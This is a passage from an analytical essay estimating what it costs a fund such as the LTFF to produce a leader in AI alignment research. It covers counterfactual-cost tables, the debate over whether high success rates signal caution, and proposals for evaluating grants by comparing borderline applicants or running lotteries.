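If each leader received one grant and half of them would have led anyway, both costs double. The science studies give some idea of how large $a$ could be, although they measured different outcomes. In the Dutch data, 10% of applicants who narrowly missed the first grant won a mid-career grant, compared with 26% of those who narrowly won the first, so about 38% of the winners' successes would have happened without it. For professorships the share is 68%, and in the larger replication it is about 90%.

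| Share who would have led anyway | Cost if 1 in 20 lead | Cost if 1 in 5 lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $860,000 | $215,000 |
| 38% | $1.4 million | $350,000 |
| 50% | $1.72 million | $430,000 |
| 68% | $2.7 million | $670,000 |
| 90% | $8.6 million | $2.15 million |

Uncertainty about the counterfactual therefore affects the cost more than uncertainty about the success rate. Raising the success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5 changes the cost by a factor of four, while moving from the top of the table to the bottom changes it by a factor of ten.

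Repeat grants raise all these figures. The costs would triple if every grantee got three grants, but funders renew selectively. Suppose 100 people each get one grant and the most promising 20 get three more. That makes 160 grants, or 1.6 per person. The cost per leader then rises from $860,000 to about $1.4 million at the lower success rate, and from $215,000 to $344,000 at the higher one. Both results double if half of the leaders would have become leaders without the grants.

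Funding one researcher can cost far more than the average grant. Turner's individual LTFF awards from 2019 to 2023 total about $341,500, as much as eight average grants, not counting the grant to his team. Kosoy's two grants total roughly $200,000. During the second, MIRI paid half of her stipend, about another $100,000, so counting only the fund's money understates the cost of her work.

Only part of this money should be counted as the cost of finding a leader. A first grant mostly tests whether someone is any good, but by the fifth the fund is paying a known researcher to continue, and it needs to know what they would do if it stopped. By then they may have job offers that a newcomer couldn't get, so the grant may do less to keep them in the field, even if the research it pays for is much better.

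### When a high success rate is a bad sign

These costs are calculated as if every leader were equally valuable, but one agenda may matter more than all the others a fund supports. For this reason, a reader of Sempere's review took the fairly high success rate it reported as a sign of too much caution. A fund can raise its success rate by choosing people with sensible-looking plans and predictable results, but it may then turn away the few who would have produced most of the value.

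Suppose two funds each make 100 grants. The cautious fund has 65 successes worth one unit each. The bold fund has 22 successes, of which 20 are worth one unit each and two are worth 100 each, so it produces 220 units, more than the cautious fund. But if the two large successes are worth only 10 units each, the bold fund produces 40 units, fewer than the cautious fund. The funds produce the same total when each large success is worth 22.5 units.

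Sempere replied that the argument works only if projects fall into a few distinct levels of value. He pictured a bag of golden tickets, sure things and duds. If sure things are worth little, drawing fewer of them might be encouraging, because it suggests the fund is drawing from the risky part of the bag. He thought the value of real projects was more likely to vary continuously, with many small successes and a few enormous ones. In that case, somebody who keeps failing, even modestly, is less likely to have an enormous success.

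A power law, a common model of such outcomes, makes his point precise. Suppose the chance that a grant is worth more than $v$ is

$$P(V > v) = \left(\frac{s}{v}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad v \ge s$$

where $s$ reflects the general quality of the fund's choices and $\alpha$ how quickly large successes become rare. If a fund doubles $s$, it multiplies its chance of clearing any higher bar by $2^{\alpha}$, or about 2.3 when $\alpha = 1.2$. Modest and enormous successes become more common together, so a high success rate is good news. A fund faces a trade-off only if choosing safe projects changes the shape of the distribution, for instance by cutting off the top.

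Another participant worried that managers might systematically miss the outliers. Their grants could then, in theory, be worth less on average than grants chosen by lottery from all the applicants. The participant didn't believe this was true of the LTFF, but offered it as an example of how misleading a success rate can be.

Success rates from small reviews can't settle the argument. If 2% of grants produce an enormous success, a set of 23, the number Sempere sorted, would contain none 63% of the time, and even a set of 100 would contain none 13% of the time. One reader suggested adding a category for grants that did far better than expected and focusing mainly on whether any grants qualified. That would be more informative than the overall success rate, but comparing two funds this way would require several hundred grants.

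### An evaluation a funder could run

The LTFF's records could support a version of the Dutch study, since its managers gave applications numerical ratings. Bergal and colleagues report 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and the managers approved half of the applications they assessed in full, so there should be roughly as many applicants from that period who were rejected after a full assessment. An evaluator would select the applicants who wanted to do independent alignment research and were rated close to the funding threshold, then look up what became of the funded and rejected ones. Whoever judged the outcomes shouldn't know who had been funded.

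The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, which allows a second comparison, between applicants whose middling rating was enough for a grant in May 2022 and applicants with the same rating in February 2023, when it no longer was. This comparison depends on the managers having rated consistently over time, which the fund could check by asking them to re-rate some old applications without seeing the original scores.

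FTX also collapsed between the two periods, so people rejected in 2023 had fewer other funders to try. To allow for this, an evaluator could measure how outcomes changed among applicants rated well above both bars, who would have got a grant in either period, and subtract that change from the difference among middling applicants. The correction would be imperfect, because strong applicants probably find other support more easily.

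The numbers are the main obstacle. The table gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, with illustrative rates:

| Outcome after five years | Without the grant | With the grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads an agenda | 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| Leads an agenda | 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| Leads an agenda | 5% | 15% | about 140 |
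| Still does alignment research | 40% | 60% | about 95 |

If the 327 grants were spread evenly over the 16 months, about 245 were made in 2022, and the higher bar would have excluded 28% of those, or about 70. Going by the share in the 2019 rounds, perhaps 20 of those 70 paid for independent alignment research, which is too few for any row of the table. Including every fund that has kept ratings might produce 70 people on each side of the line. That would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to about 63% in the share who stay in the field, but not to detect a plausible effect on leadership.

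Even with a large sample, a manager who likes an applicant might bias the results by raising a rating to just above the funding threshold, so the evaluator should check for a cluster of scores there. Some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, as Byrnes did. The study would then measure the effect of getting a grant from this fund, which is probably smaller than the effect of having any grant. Since 52 of the 327 grantees opted out of public reports, the evaluator should publish only totals.

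Studying borderline applicants is also least informative about the people who may matter most. Wentworth's 2021 application, for example, was far from the cutoff. The method can help a fund decide whether to raise or lower its bar, but it can't show whether the fund was responsible for its biggest successes. To find that out, an evaluator would have to ask grantees and their references what the grantees would have done without the money, preferably when they apply, before anyone knows the results.

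New funds could collect better evidence from the start. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Lightcone Commons has imported almost all of the LTFF applications it had permission to import. Lightcone Commons has no single cutoff for funding because its donors follow different evaluators. Some funders in the large replication had no strict cutoff either, so the researchers estimated one for each competition and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it.

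Choosing at random among near-ties would be simpler and more convincing. Suppose that each quarter a group of donors identified 20 independent researchers they could hardly choose between, and drew lots to fund 10. After ten rounds, or two and a half years, the funded and unfunded groups would each have 100 people, enough to test whether grants keep people in alignment research. After fourteen rounds each would have 140, enough to detect a rise in leadership from 5% to 15% after another five years. The grants would cost nothing extra, since the donors would have funded ten of the twenty anyway. The application form would have to explain the lottery and ask all applicants for permission to follow up, whether or not they are funded.
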